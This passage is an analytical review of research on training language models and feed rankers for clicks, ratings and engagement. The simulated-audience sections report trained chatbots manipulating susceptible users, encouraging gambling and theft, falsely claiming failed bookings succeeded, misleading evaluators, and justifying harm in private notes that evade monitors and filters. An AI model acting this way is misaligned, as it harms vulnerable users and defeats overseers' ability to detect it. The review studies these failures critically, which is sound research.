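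This probably helps because a reason can apply to many different headlines. A model can build a headline around a protagonist in thousands of ways, but it can follow a preference for "shocking" only by repeating the word. In an experiment with 23,437 tested headlines, human evaluators preferred the new method's headlines 38% of the time and the standard method's 31.5%. If the rest were ties, the new method won about 55% of the decided comparisons. It also reduced clickbait, exaggeration and the loss of vocabulary, though the researchers had not targeted any of these directly. Penalising clickbait directly did not improve all the measures at once.

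The method makes crude repetition less likely, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between clicks and readers' welfare. The researchers keep hypotheses that help generate engaging headlines, and the abstract gives the curiosity gap as one example. "People click on attacks against a group they dislike" could also qualify, since such headlines got 14.1% more clicks in the analysis described in the last section. The trained model might then write varied, fluent headlines that disparage out-groups. Someone would still have to decide that the model shouldn't use this hypothesis, even though it is correct.

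### Constraints on what the model may write

An alternative is to restrict the model's style as it writes. In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) argue that clickbait is ordinary journalistic technique taken too far. On this view, a headline can hold something back to interest the reader, as long as it keeps the main fact.

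Their system leaves the language model's weights alone and adjusts its choice of each next word. It scores each candidate word as

log-probability under the language model + λ₁ × engagement score − λ₂ × clickbait score

The engagement score measures whether the headline so far uses chosen techniques, such as a question or an emotional appeal. The clickbait score estimates how likely the headline is to become clickbait. Raising λ₁ strengthens the chosen techniques, which λ₂ restrains as it increases. If one candidate has a clickbait score of 0.9 and another has 0.2, setting λ₂ to 1 instead of 0 roughly halves the first candidate's probability relative to the second's.

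Aperstein and colleagues had another language model rewrite neutral Reuters headlines as clickbait, then trained the two scoring models to tell the two kinds apart, so neither score comes from clicks. The clickbait scorer separated them almost perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that this was to be expected, because they had generated the clickbait according to explicit rules.

The rewritten headlines appear only as examples, with no click data or human ratings. The examples are mixed. One original headline reported that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million contract. The system without the clickbait penalty turned this into a question about what was behind the Pentagon's investment. The system with the penalty produced a headline that described the deal as "lucrative" and included the question "But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" This second version omits the amount and suggests waste, which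 the original did not.

The formula doesn't compare the rewritten headline with the article, although the researchers describe their aim as engagement without loss of faithfulness. The clickbait scorer reads only the headline and penalises an exaggerated style, so a false headline in the sober tone of a news agency, such as "Walking cures high blood pressure, trial proves", could easily get through. The system could also reject a true headline about something extraordinary.

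A reward can directly include faithfulness to the source. According to Wang, Luo and colleagues, a 2021 system called UMPG combined rewards for clicks, writing quality and faithfulness, and RELATE's reward penalises factual errors. Such terms are only as good as the model that checks the facts, and they still allow accurate headlines that play on fear. Even so, checking claims against their source addresses factual errors, which clicks or a judgement of style can easily miss.

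### Effects on readers

*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) is unusual in reporting some data on what readers did after clicking. It describes a headline system tested on an information feed with about 100 million daily users. One model writes varied headlines, and another chooses among them using real-time feedback. Compared with the existing system, the new one raised CTR by 2.57%, impressions that the platform counted as effective by 0.79%, and the time users spent reading by 0.87%. The researchers conclude that the headlines serve users' real interests and are not merely clickbait.

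Clicks rose by about 3.4% because both impressions and CTR increased. If the 0.87% increase was in total reading time, the average time per click fell by about 2.4%. The figures would then show only a slight gain for readers as a group, assuming every minute of reading had the same value. Some readers might have spent longer on articles they enjoyed while others opened more articles that disappointed them, which the total would not show. A reader may also spend longer on an article because she is looking for something that the headline promised and the article doesn't contain.

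Conversions are a stronger sign than clicks alone that people found something they wanted, because a purchase costs money. But customers can regret a purchase, and an exaggerated claim can lead to a purchase as well as a click. Baidu could learn more from refunds and complaints than from the conversion rate alone. This data would also cost less to collect than survey responses, although many dissatisfied customers never complain.

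Meta's trial was also limited in what it could show about users because it randomised advertisers, so the same person could see texts from both AdLlama and the imitation model. Meta could have compared how often people hid the two kinds of advertisement or reported them as misleading. But it could not have used this trial to find out whether months of click-trained advertising make people trust advertisements less or use Facebook less. For that, Meta would have to randomly assign users to see texts from only one of the models, and follow both groups for long enough to see whether they changed.

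## Language models trained on simulated audiences

Meta's trial of AdLlama measured clicks but not whether the advertisements were accurate. Researchers without access to a large platform can't run trials like that, but they can use language models to simulate an audience. They train a second model to write text that the simulated audience approves of, then check how else its writing has changed.

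The simulated people in these experiments pick one of two texts or rate a chatbot's answer, rather than clicking. But picking between two texts on sight is close to what readers do in a headline test, and training amplifies whatever earns the reward, whether the reward comes from clicks, votes or ratings. The experiments can therefore show which harmful side effects are possible, though not how common they would be with real clicks. They also measure harms that the field trials left out.

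### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions told them to stay faithful to the source. (Moloch, in the essay that inspired the title, stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

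For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people each chose one. GPT-4o-mini simulated all 20 from short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The simulated people saw only the two texts, so they couldn't check either against the source.

The researchers used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the version that the majority chose. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each simulated person thought of the two versions. Each trained model then competed against its untrained self on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the texts for various harms. All figures are percentages:

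| Measure | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** contests won | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| **Elections:** contests won | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
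| Populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| **Social media:** contests won | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, is for Qwen trained with text feedback. Its rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. Llama's rate on the same task fell under both methods.

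The abstract describes the results less accurately than the tables do. It reports a "6.3% increase in sales", but the figure means that simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time instead of 50%. Every shopper had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not rise.

The abstract also pairs gains from one model or method with harms from another. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama with text feedback, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The increases for Llama with text feedback were 26.2% and 8.5%, so the mismatch understates the rise in disinformation and overstates the rise in populism.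 The social media figures all come from one model and method.

### What the judge counted as harm

"Disinformation" has a narrow meaning in this study. GPT-4o flagged a text if it contained any number that the source did not. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80. The test would miss a false statement without numbers, such as "Walking cures high blood pressure", and would flag a true statistic that was missing from the source. For populism, the judge looked for charged phrases such as "the system is broken", which a candidate may sincerely believe.

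Misrepresentation is closer to what most people would call deception. Before training, a pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning it mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as silicone, though the product description did not say so.

GPT-4o's verdicts matched human ones on 88 of the 100 texts El and Zou used to check it. But half of those texts were supposed to be harmful, whereas GPT-4o flagged only 1% to 3% of sales pitches. A judge that wrongly flagged one honest pitch in 100 could easily pass such a check and still produce a large part of the measured rate. That error would affect the figures before and after training equally, so it couldn't create a rise unless training also made the judge more likely to flag honest pitches, perhaps by making them more enthusiastic.

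Chance could explain several of the smaller changes. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024, and more than half the time, two equally honest models would differ by at least that much. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is far too large to be due to chance. The next clearest change in disinformation on that task is a fall, in Llama trained with text feedback, and chance would produce a fall that large only about one time in 25. El and Zou's standard deviations come from running the judge three times, so they mostly measure the judge's consistency.

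El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by more on average than before, but the harms were less consistent. Trained models showed more harm than untrained ones in 13 of 20 comparisons, down from 18 with the character sketches. Misrepresentation and populism rose in every case, while election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. El and Zou acknowledge that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and the type of harm.

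### Whether the harm paid for the success

El and Zou tested whether people would react as the simulated shoppers had by showing 38 participants pitches for 49 products. In 520 of 925 answers (56.2%), participants said the pitch by Llama trained with text feedback would make them more likely to buy. The simulated shoppers had chosen that model's pitches 55.9% of the time.

The researchers calculate that chance would produce a lead this large less than once in 5,000 tries, but they treat all 925 answers as independent. About 19 people judged each pair of pitches, and their answers may have been correlated because they were comparing the same two pitches. If the share preferring the trained model varied from product to product with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, chance would produce the same lead about once in 30 tries. The result is still fairly good evidence that the training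 made the pitches more appealing to people.

It isn't evidence that people rewarded deception. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 pitches would have contained any.

The same reasoning applies to the simulated contests. Suppose every additional pitch with a misrepresentation won a contest that it would otherwise have had an even chance of winning. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose by 0.32 percentage points under text feedback, so these pitches would add only 0.16 points to its win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. For Qwen's social media posts, the additional unsupported numbers could account for at most about 1.6 points of the 7.5-point rise in win rate. Qwen's sales pitches had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57%, but won hardly any more contests than before.

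On these figures, a company could discard every flagged text and keep most of the gain, so the word "bargain" overstates how much success depends on the harm. This conclusion would be weaker if the judge missed a lot of deception. *Evolving Deception* (2026), which studied language-model agents competing in bids, also found that deception could increase without raising win rates. This happened when the agents were given explicit permission to deceive, before they had any chance to learn from experience.

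El and Zou's experiment also lacks a useful control. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training even when the new examples are harmless. Some of the rise in harm may therefore have nothing to do with what the audience liked. Training a third copy on versions picked at random, instead of by the audience, would have shown how much of the harm came from competing for approval.

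### Simulated users who reward bad advice

An earlier experiment provides stronger evidence that harmful behaviour follows the reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the chatbot learned |
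|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something risky | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | An opinion on a political question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

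The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in most settings. Another copy of the same model usually played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini played the user in the advice setting because the smaller model wasn't realistic enough. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more answers like the first group and fewer like the second, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

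Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

The chatbot learned this without planning far ahead. In the main experiments, conversations lasted one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. A chatbot can learn from the next rating alone to exploit a weakness the user already has, whereas long horizons were central to Russell's argument about changing people's tastes.

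Some settings were deliberately unfavourable. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took the risky action had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, but they were trying to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. The results therefore depend on the assumption that at least some people would give a thumbs-up to answers like these.

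### Targeting a small minority

Few real users would reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging them to steal. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a simulated audience in which only a small share of users rewarded harmful answers. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, which suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

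Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. For example, if encouragement raised a susceptible user's rating by four points and lowered anyone else's by five, encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by about 4.8 points, but encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.08.

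Selecting the best-rated conversations for training magnifies the small gain of 0.08. Out of 1,600 conversations, 32 would be with susceptible users and 100 would count as thumbs-up. If the susceptible users all gave very high ratings for encouragement, they could supply almost a third of the positive examples. Real ratings could be skewed in a similar way if susceptible users rate answers more often than other users do.

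The chatbot could learn to target users without being told that they were gullible. In one variation, half the users were susceptible, and the profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had when the profiles mentioned gullibility, perhaps because describing someone as gullible had prompted it to be careful. In another variation, both kinds of user had identical profiles and opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

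These comparisons provide something like the control that El and Zou's experiment lacked. The chatbot's behaviour depended on which users had rewarded bad advice. If fine-tuning had simply eroded its safety training, it would have behaved badly with everyone.

Targeting also requires information about the person. A publisher that shows everyone the same headline can't aim it at gullible readers, though a headline that works mainly on them could still get the most clicks. A feed that ranks posts using someone's click history has plenty of information, and so would a language model that wrote a different headline for each reader. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that paid raters are harder to exploit individually because the model usually has no information about them.

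### Attempts to prevent and detect it

The obvious remedies worked less well than the researchers expected. They first mixed examples from standard safety datasets into the training data, but the chatbot still learned most of the harmful behaviour even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned from the remaining borderline ones to give harmful answers. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter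 rarely caught this, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the error.

Standard tests also failed to reveal the problem. The trained chatbots scored about the same as the original on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores showed no difference at all. This would be expected if the chatbot misbehaves only when it sees certain cues, which a general test is unlikely to contain. Adding safety data improved the scores but did little about the therapy advice, so a developer who relied on those scores could wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

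Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not necessarily help either. When the researchers let a trained chatbot write private notes before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor looking for openly malicious reasoning would usually have found none. The researchers also warn that such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers.

In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, only about 20 would involve the susceptible 2% of users, and their results would barely affect the average. A developer would do better to examine conversations with different kinds of users separately, particularly those that the chatbot's training rewarded most.

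### How well simulated people stand in for real ones

Simulated people may be easier to fool than real ones. El and Zou's simulated shoppers couldn't look up a product, return it or warn their friends, and the researchers say that real users might penalise invented details, which would reduce the harm. A language model may also favour writing that resembles its own. These differences matter much more for whether someone comes back than for a first click, because real people also click before they can check what is behind a headline. A simulation in which each shopper makes a single choice can't measure whether people come back.

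El and Zou also argue that people may soon send AI agents to shop for them, in which case training against simulated customers would closely match the real market. That could make their results more relevant to online shopping, but it wouldn't make them more informative about what people click on.

Williams and colleagues instead argue that it doesn't matter if most users are sensible as long as a small minority are not. Their account of the mechanism is persuasive, but the size of that minority is unknown. They add that repeatedly deploying manipulative chatbots to real people would be costly and could be unethical. They point instead to a concurrent experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating them on factual and coding questions.

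Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of either study. Some later projects used real people or larger models, but each tested only part of the claim.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on political issues with 76,977 participants. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. This supports El and Zou's concern with evidence from real people, on a far larger scale, although the study measured changes in belief, not clicks. Tailoring messages to individuals had less effect than training or prompting. This is consistent with the targeting result, because a political argument can persuade many people at once, whereas encouragement to gamble pleased only a few.

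Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, came closer to repeating the whole process with real users. The researchers, all at Meta, trained a reward model to predict which of its chatbot's messages would get a heart, a reaction that users give by holding down on a message. They then used that reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and tested three versions on the public:

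| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% rise means about 28 more per 100,000 messages. According to the paper's introduction, the increase came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score and lower safety scores.

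The chatbot became more cheerful and began ending conversations for no reason, apparently because users often give a heart to a friendly goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. If that held in the live test, the extra goodbyes would explain only about 2 points of the 28-percentage-point gain. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. The most noticeable bad habit contributed little, as was the case with misrepresentation in El and Zou's sales pitches.

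Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be especially open to influence. But Han and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot deceived or manipulated anyone, so their test neither confirms nor refutes the results with simulated users. The closest case at full scale is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether some real users reward harmful answers, using more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave more favourable ratings than average to conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a story of persecution or scripting messages to a partner.

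Users who had sent a message written by Claude and regretted it tended to give low ratings, but users who had apparently come to believe something false because of the conversation still gave higher ratings than average. Developers can therefore use thumbs-down ratings, unlike clicks, to detect harm that users recognise, but neither signal reveals false beliefs that users still hold.

These ratings came from users who chose to give them, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. In a separate sample of Claude conversations, about 0.3% showed signs of severe vulnerability, compared with 2% in the targeting experiment, though a vulnerable person won't necessarily reward harmful advice.

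Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful responses and used the reward model to choose among them. Selecting more strongly for high-scoring answers changed the share of harmful answers little. This suggests that a broader reward can avoid the preference for harmful answers that users' ratings seem to show, even if it doesn't do much to discourage such answers. However, the researchers did not train a chatbot on the scores, the step that produced the manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

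## Comparing engagement-ranked feeds with what users say they want

Posts that attack political opponents get a lot of engagement, but this doesn't show that ranking by engagement shows people more of them. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found the pattern on Facebook and Twitter, but acknowledge that it is a correlation and they can't tell what the platforms' algorithms contribute. A user may see hostile posts because she follows hostile accounts. Claims that YouTube led viewers to extreme channels had the same problem. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, later studies found that viewers often reached those channels through their own subscriptions or links on other sites.

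Researchers can separate the effect of ranking from the effect of a user's choice of accounts by comparing her ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts she follows. Suppose four in ten posts in her chronological feed are angry, compared with six in ten in her ranked feed. Her choice of accounts explains four of the six, and the ranking added the other two. She may welcome those two, but researchers have to ask her to find out, because following an account gives her no way to request only its angriest posts.

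A survey also needs the chronological feed for comparison, because a user may dislike what she sees because of the accounts she follows rather than the ranking. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared the two kinds of feed and found more emotional posts in the ranked one. We can't tell from that result alone whether the ranking exploits a weakness or finds what people would have chosen.

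### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli and colleagues combined both methods in an audit of Twitter (now X) from 11 to 27 February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts from each user's ranked feed. The extension covered the page during collection so that users couldn't read the posts early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts each user followed.

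Users then answered questions about all the posts, mixed in random order. For each post, they said which emotions the post's author expressed, which emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see others like it (yes, no or indifferent). If they considered a post political, they also rated its leaning, said whether it was hostile to the other side, and reported how it made them feel about each side.

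The table gives the differences between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations:

| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by authors | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by authors | +0.22 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Anxiety felt by readers | +0.12 |
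| Sadness felt by readers | +0.09 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

The standard deviation measures how much chronological feeds differ from user to user. If those differences follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 standard deviations would take a typical user from a feed angrier than 50% of chronological feeds to one angrier than 68% of them. A rise of 0.24 would take her from 50% to 59%. These shifts would be smaller if measured against the differences between single posts, because single posts vary much more than averages of ten.

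The figures for partisanship and hostility also depend on both how many posts were political and how partisan or hostile those posts were, because Milli and colleagues scored every non-political post as zero on these measures in their 2023 preprint. If a feed had four political posts in ten instead of three, its average partisanship would rise by a third even if each political post were no more partisan. The result for anger is easier to interpret, because the researchers also compared political posts separately. Among the political posts that the algorithm chose, their writers expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger, and readers felt 0.37 more.

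Users very slightly preferred the ranked feed as a whole, but they wanted its political posts less than those in their chronological feeds. Suppose that "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and that users' averages have a standard deviation of 0.4. The ranked feed would then get one more "yes" in place of an "indifferent" in about every 42 posts overall. Among political posts, it would get one more "indifferent" in place of a "yes" in about every 14.

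The paper's abstract concludes that the algorithm does poorly at giving users what they say they want, but it mentions only the political posts. That conclusion is fair for the political posts but not for the whole feed. Even so, Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a defender of engagement ranking might have expected them to prefer the ranked posts by more than 0.06.

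The ranked feed left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, and anger increased most. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness and less of the other three emotions, because platforms test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back.

The audit tested a ranker trained on more than clicks. According to Twitter's documentation from April 2023, the ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposts, replies, watching a video and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. We can't tell from the audit which of these brought in the angry posts. The researchers also left out advertisements.

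The participants were not typical Twitter users. About 77% leaned left, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Most of the political effects appeared among both left- and right-leaning users, though left-leaning users did not feel significantly better about their own side. The results were similar when GPT-4 rated the posts' anger, partisanship and hostility, so the findings don't depend only on how readers interpreted posts they disliked.

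### A feed rebuilt from the answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranks by stated preference. They took the roughly 20 posts that each user had rated, put those marked "yes" first and those marked "no" last, and kept the top ten. They broke ties at random, so a user who answered "yes" to 14 posts would get a random ten of them.

Posts in the rebuilt feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in the engagement-ranked feed, and readers' reactions differed in the same way. The rebuilt feed was also less partisan and less hostile. Almost all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed was less partisan mainly because it had fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ detectably between the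 two feeds.

People may therefore object to hostility mostly when they are its target. If so, a platform that gave everyone what they asked for could make each user's feed more pleasant without making users more tolerant of one another. But each user had only 20 posts to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement. Someone who would have welcomed a polite post from an opponent may not have had one to choose, but a platform has far more posts and could offer her one.

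When the researchers broke ties between posts that a user wanted equally by favouring the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without an increase in posts from the user's own side. Users' answers leave so many posts tied that a platform can often pursue another goal without overriding what users say they want. However, none of the participants used either of the rebuilt feeds, so nobody knows whether participants would have enjoyed the feeds or come back as often.

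In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues give a reason to expect stated preferences to reduce bias. They argue that people make some choices automatically and others deliberately, and that an algorithm trained on quick reactions will reproduce the biases in those reactions. According to Milli and colleagues' summary of the paper's Facebook evidence, ranking by engagement showed people more content from others of their own race or religion, while ranking by stated preferences showed them less.

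In the Twitter audit, stated preferences had the opposite effect for political groups. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own political side even on reflection. Few people would defend preferring posts from their own race, but many would say they want to hear from those who share their politics. Asking people to reflect removes only the biases they would reject after thinking about them.

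### Stated values, likes and replies

A later study compared X feeds with people's broader values instead of asking about individual posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. They asked users about 19 values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. They then examined which posts from accounts the users followed were more likely to appear in X's ranked For You feed.

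The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values common in posts from accounts they followed, so people mostly chose accounts that suited them. The correlation with the values the algorithm amplified was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

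The algorithm favoured posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for other people and nature. But a feed that doesn't match someone's values doesn't necessarily make her worse off. A person who ranks kindness above security may still want to know about a burglary on her street. The study is more useful for explaining how a ranking that learns from people's behaviour can differ from what they say matters to them than for showing whether they are worse off.

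Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts that users liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. People often reply because they disagree, but X can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

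Weighting replies much more heavily than likes can easily change the order of a feed. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a post she agrees with and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, while for a post that annoys her the chances are 2% and 0.3%. If a like counts as 1 and a reply as 27, the agreeable post scores 0.05 + 0.027 = 0.077 and the annoying one scores 0.02 + 0.081 = 0.101. The annoying post ranks higher even though she is less than half as likely to react to it. If she then replies, her reply gives the system more evidence that she replies to such posts.

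The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers recorded 961 reactions from 149 people, and about 65 of the reactions (6.8%) were replies. They say the mechanism still needs to be tested with an experiment and more data. If they are right, a feed trained on likes would depart less from users' values than one trained on replies. The study didn't measure clicks, which could express agreement, as likes usually do, or irritation, as many replies do.

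### Live tests of clickbait penalties

A platform can change how it ranks a news feed and observe whether people read more or less. Blahut, Koupil and colleagues, in *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System* (2025), tested four ways of demoting clickbait at Seznam.cz, a Czech company whose content platform has millions of daily users. The existing ranker combined predicted click-through rate with predicted reading time. A separate model scored each title for clickbait on a scale from 0 to 1.

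The simplest method multiplied an article's ranking score by a factor that depended on its clickbait score. With the researchers' settings, an article with a clickbait score of 0.1 kept 98% of its ranking score, one at 0.3 kept 70%, and one at 0.5 kept 42%. No article kept less than 40%, so extreme clickbait could still appear if its original score was about two and a half times that of an ordinary article.

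The other methods changed the ranker itself. One gave the clickbait score its own small branch of the model during training, so that the main part had less need to learn which clicks came from sensational titles. The score was then set to zero when ranking. Another added a training term that pushed predicted click-through rates down for clickbait and up for other articles. The last used reinforcement learning to move the model towards less sensational articles, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

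The researchers randomly assigned users to the different versions and compared the results with the existing ranker:

| Method | Heavy clickbait shown | CTR | Clicks | Reading time | Share of clicks that ended at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the ranking score | −77.9% | −4.2% | −2.9% | −1.5% | −3.3% |
| Separate branch | −12.1% | +0.9% | −0.6% | +0.8% | −0.3% |
| Extra training term | −81.4% | −22.0% | −14.7% | +2.2% | −13.1% |
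| Reinforcement learning | −43.5% | −27.6% | −14.6% | −3.2% | −6.1% |

With the extra training term, users clicked 14.7% less but spent 2.2% more time reading, so they read for about 20% longer per click. If every minute of reading were worth the same, these users would have been slightly better off. The lost clicks seem to have been worth little to them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a click shows what someone wants.

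However, clicks fell by less than the click-through rate, so users must have seen about 9% more items. They may have had to scroll past more articles to find one they wanted, or they may have scrolled further because fewer titles caught their attention. Reading time doesn't measure how easy or tiresome the search was.

Blahut and colleagues preferred the simplest method because it removed most of the heavy clickbait while losing few clicks. This is a reasonable choice for a business, but its effect on readers is unclear. Readers left immediately after a smaller share of clicks, but they also spent less total time reading. The researchers did not survey users, and they note that some clickbait titles lead to articles that hold people's interest. A penalty based only on the title demotes those articles too, much as a rule against curiosity gaps would have demoted good stories on Upworthy.

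### Changing people's feeds for longer

An audit compares feeds at one moment, so it can't show how months of using them affect people. Milli and colleagues compare their results with a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which measured the ranking algorithms' effects between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. The experiment found no significant effect on how much more warmly people felt towards their own political side than towards the other. The reactions that Twitter users reported after reading individual posts may therefore have faded quickly.

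Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested a narrower change. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, they used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds. This changed people's feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. They may have found an effect because they moved only hostile posts, whereas turning off a ranking changes everything in the feed. According to Milli and colleagues, demoting these posts did not reduce how often people liked or shared posts, so a platform could perhaps show less hostility without losing many likes and shares.

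Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, probably because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off.

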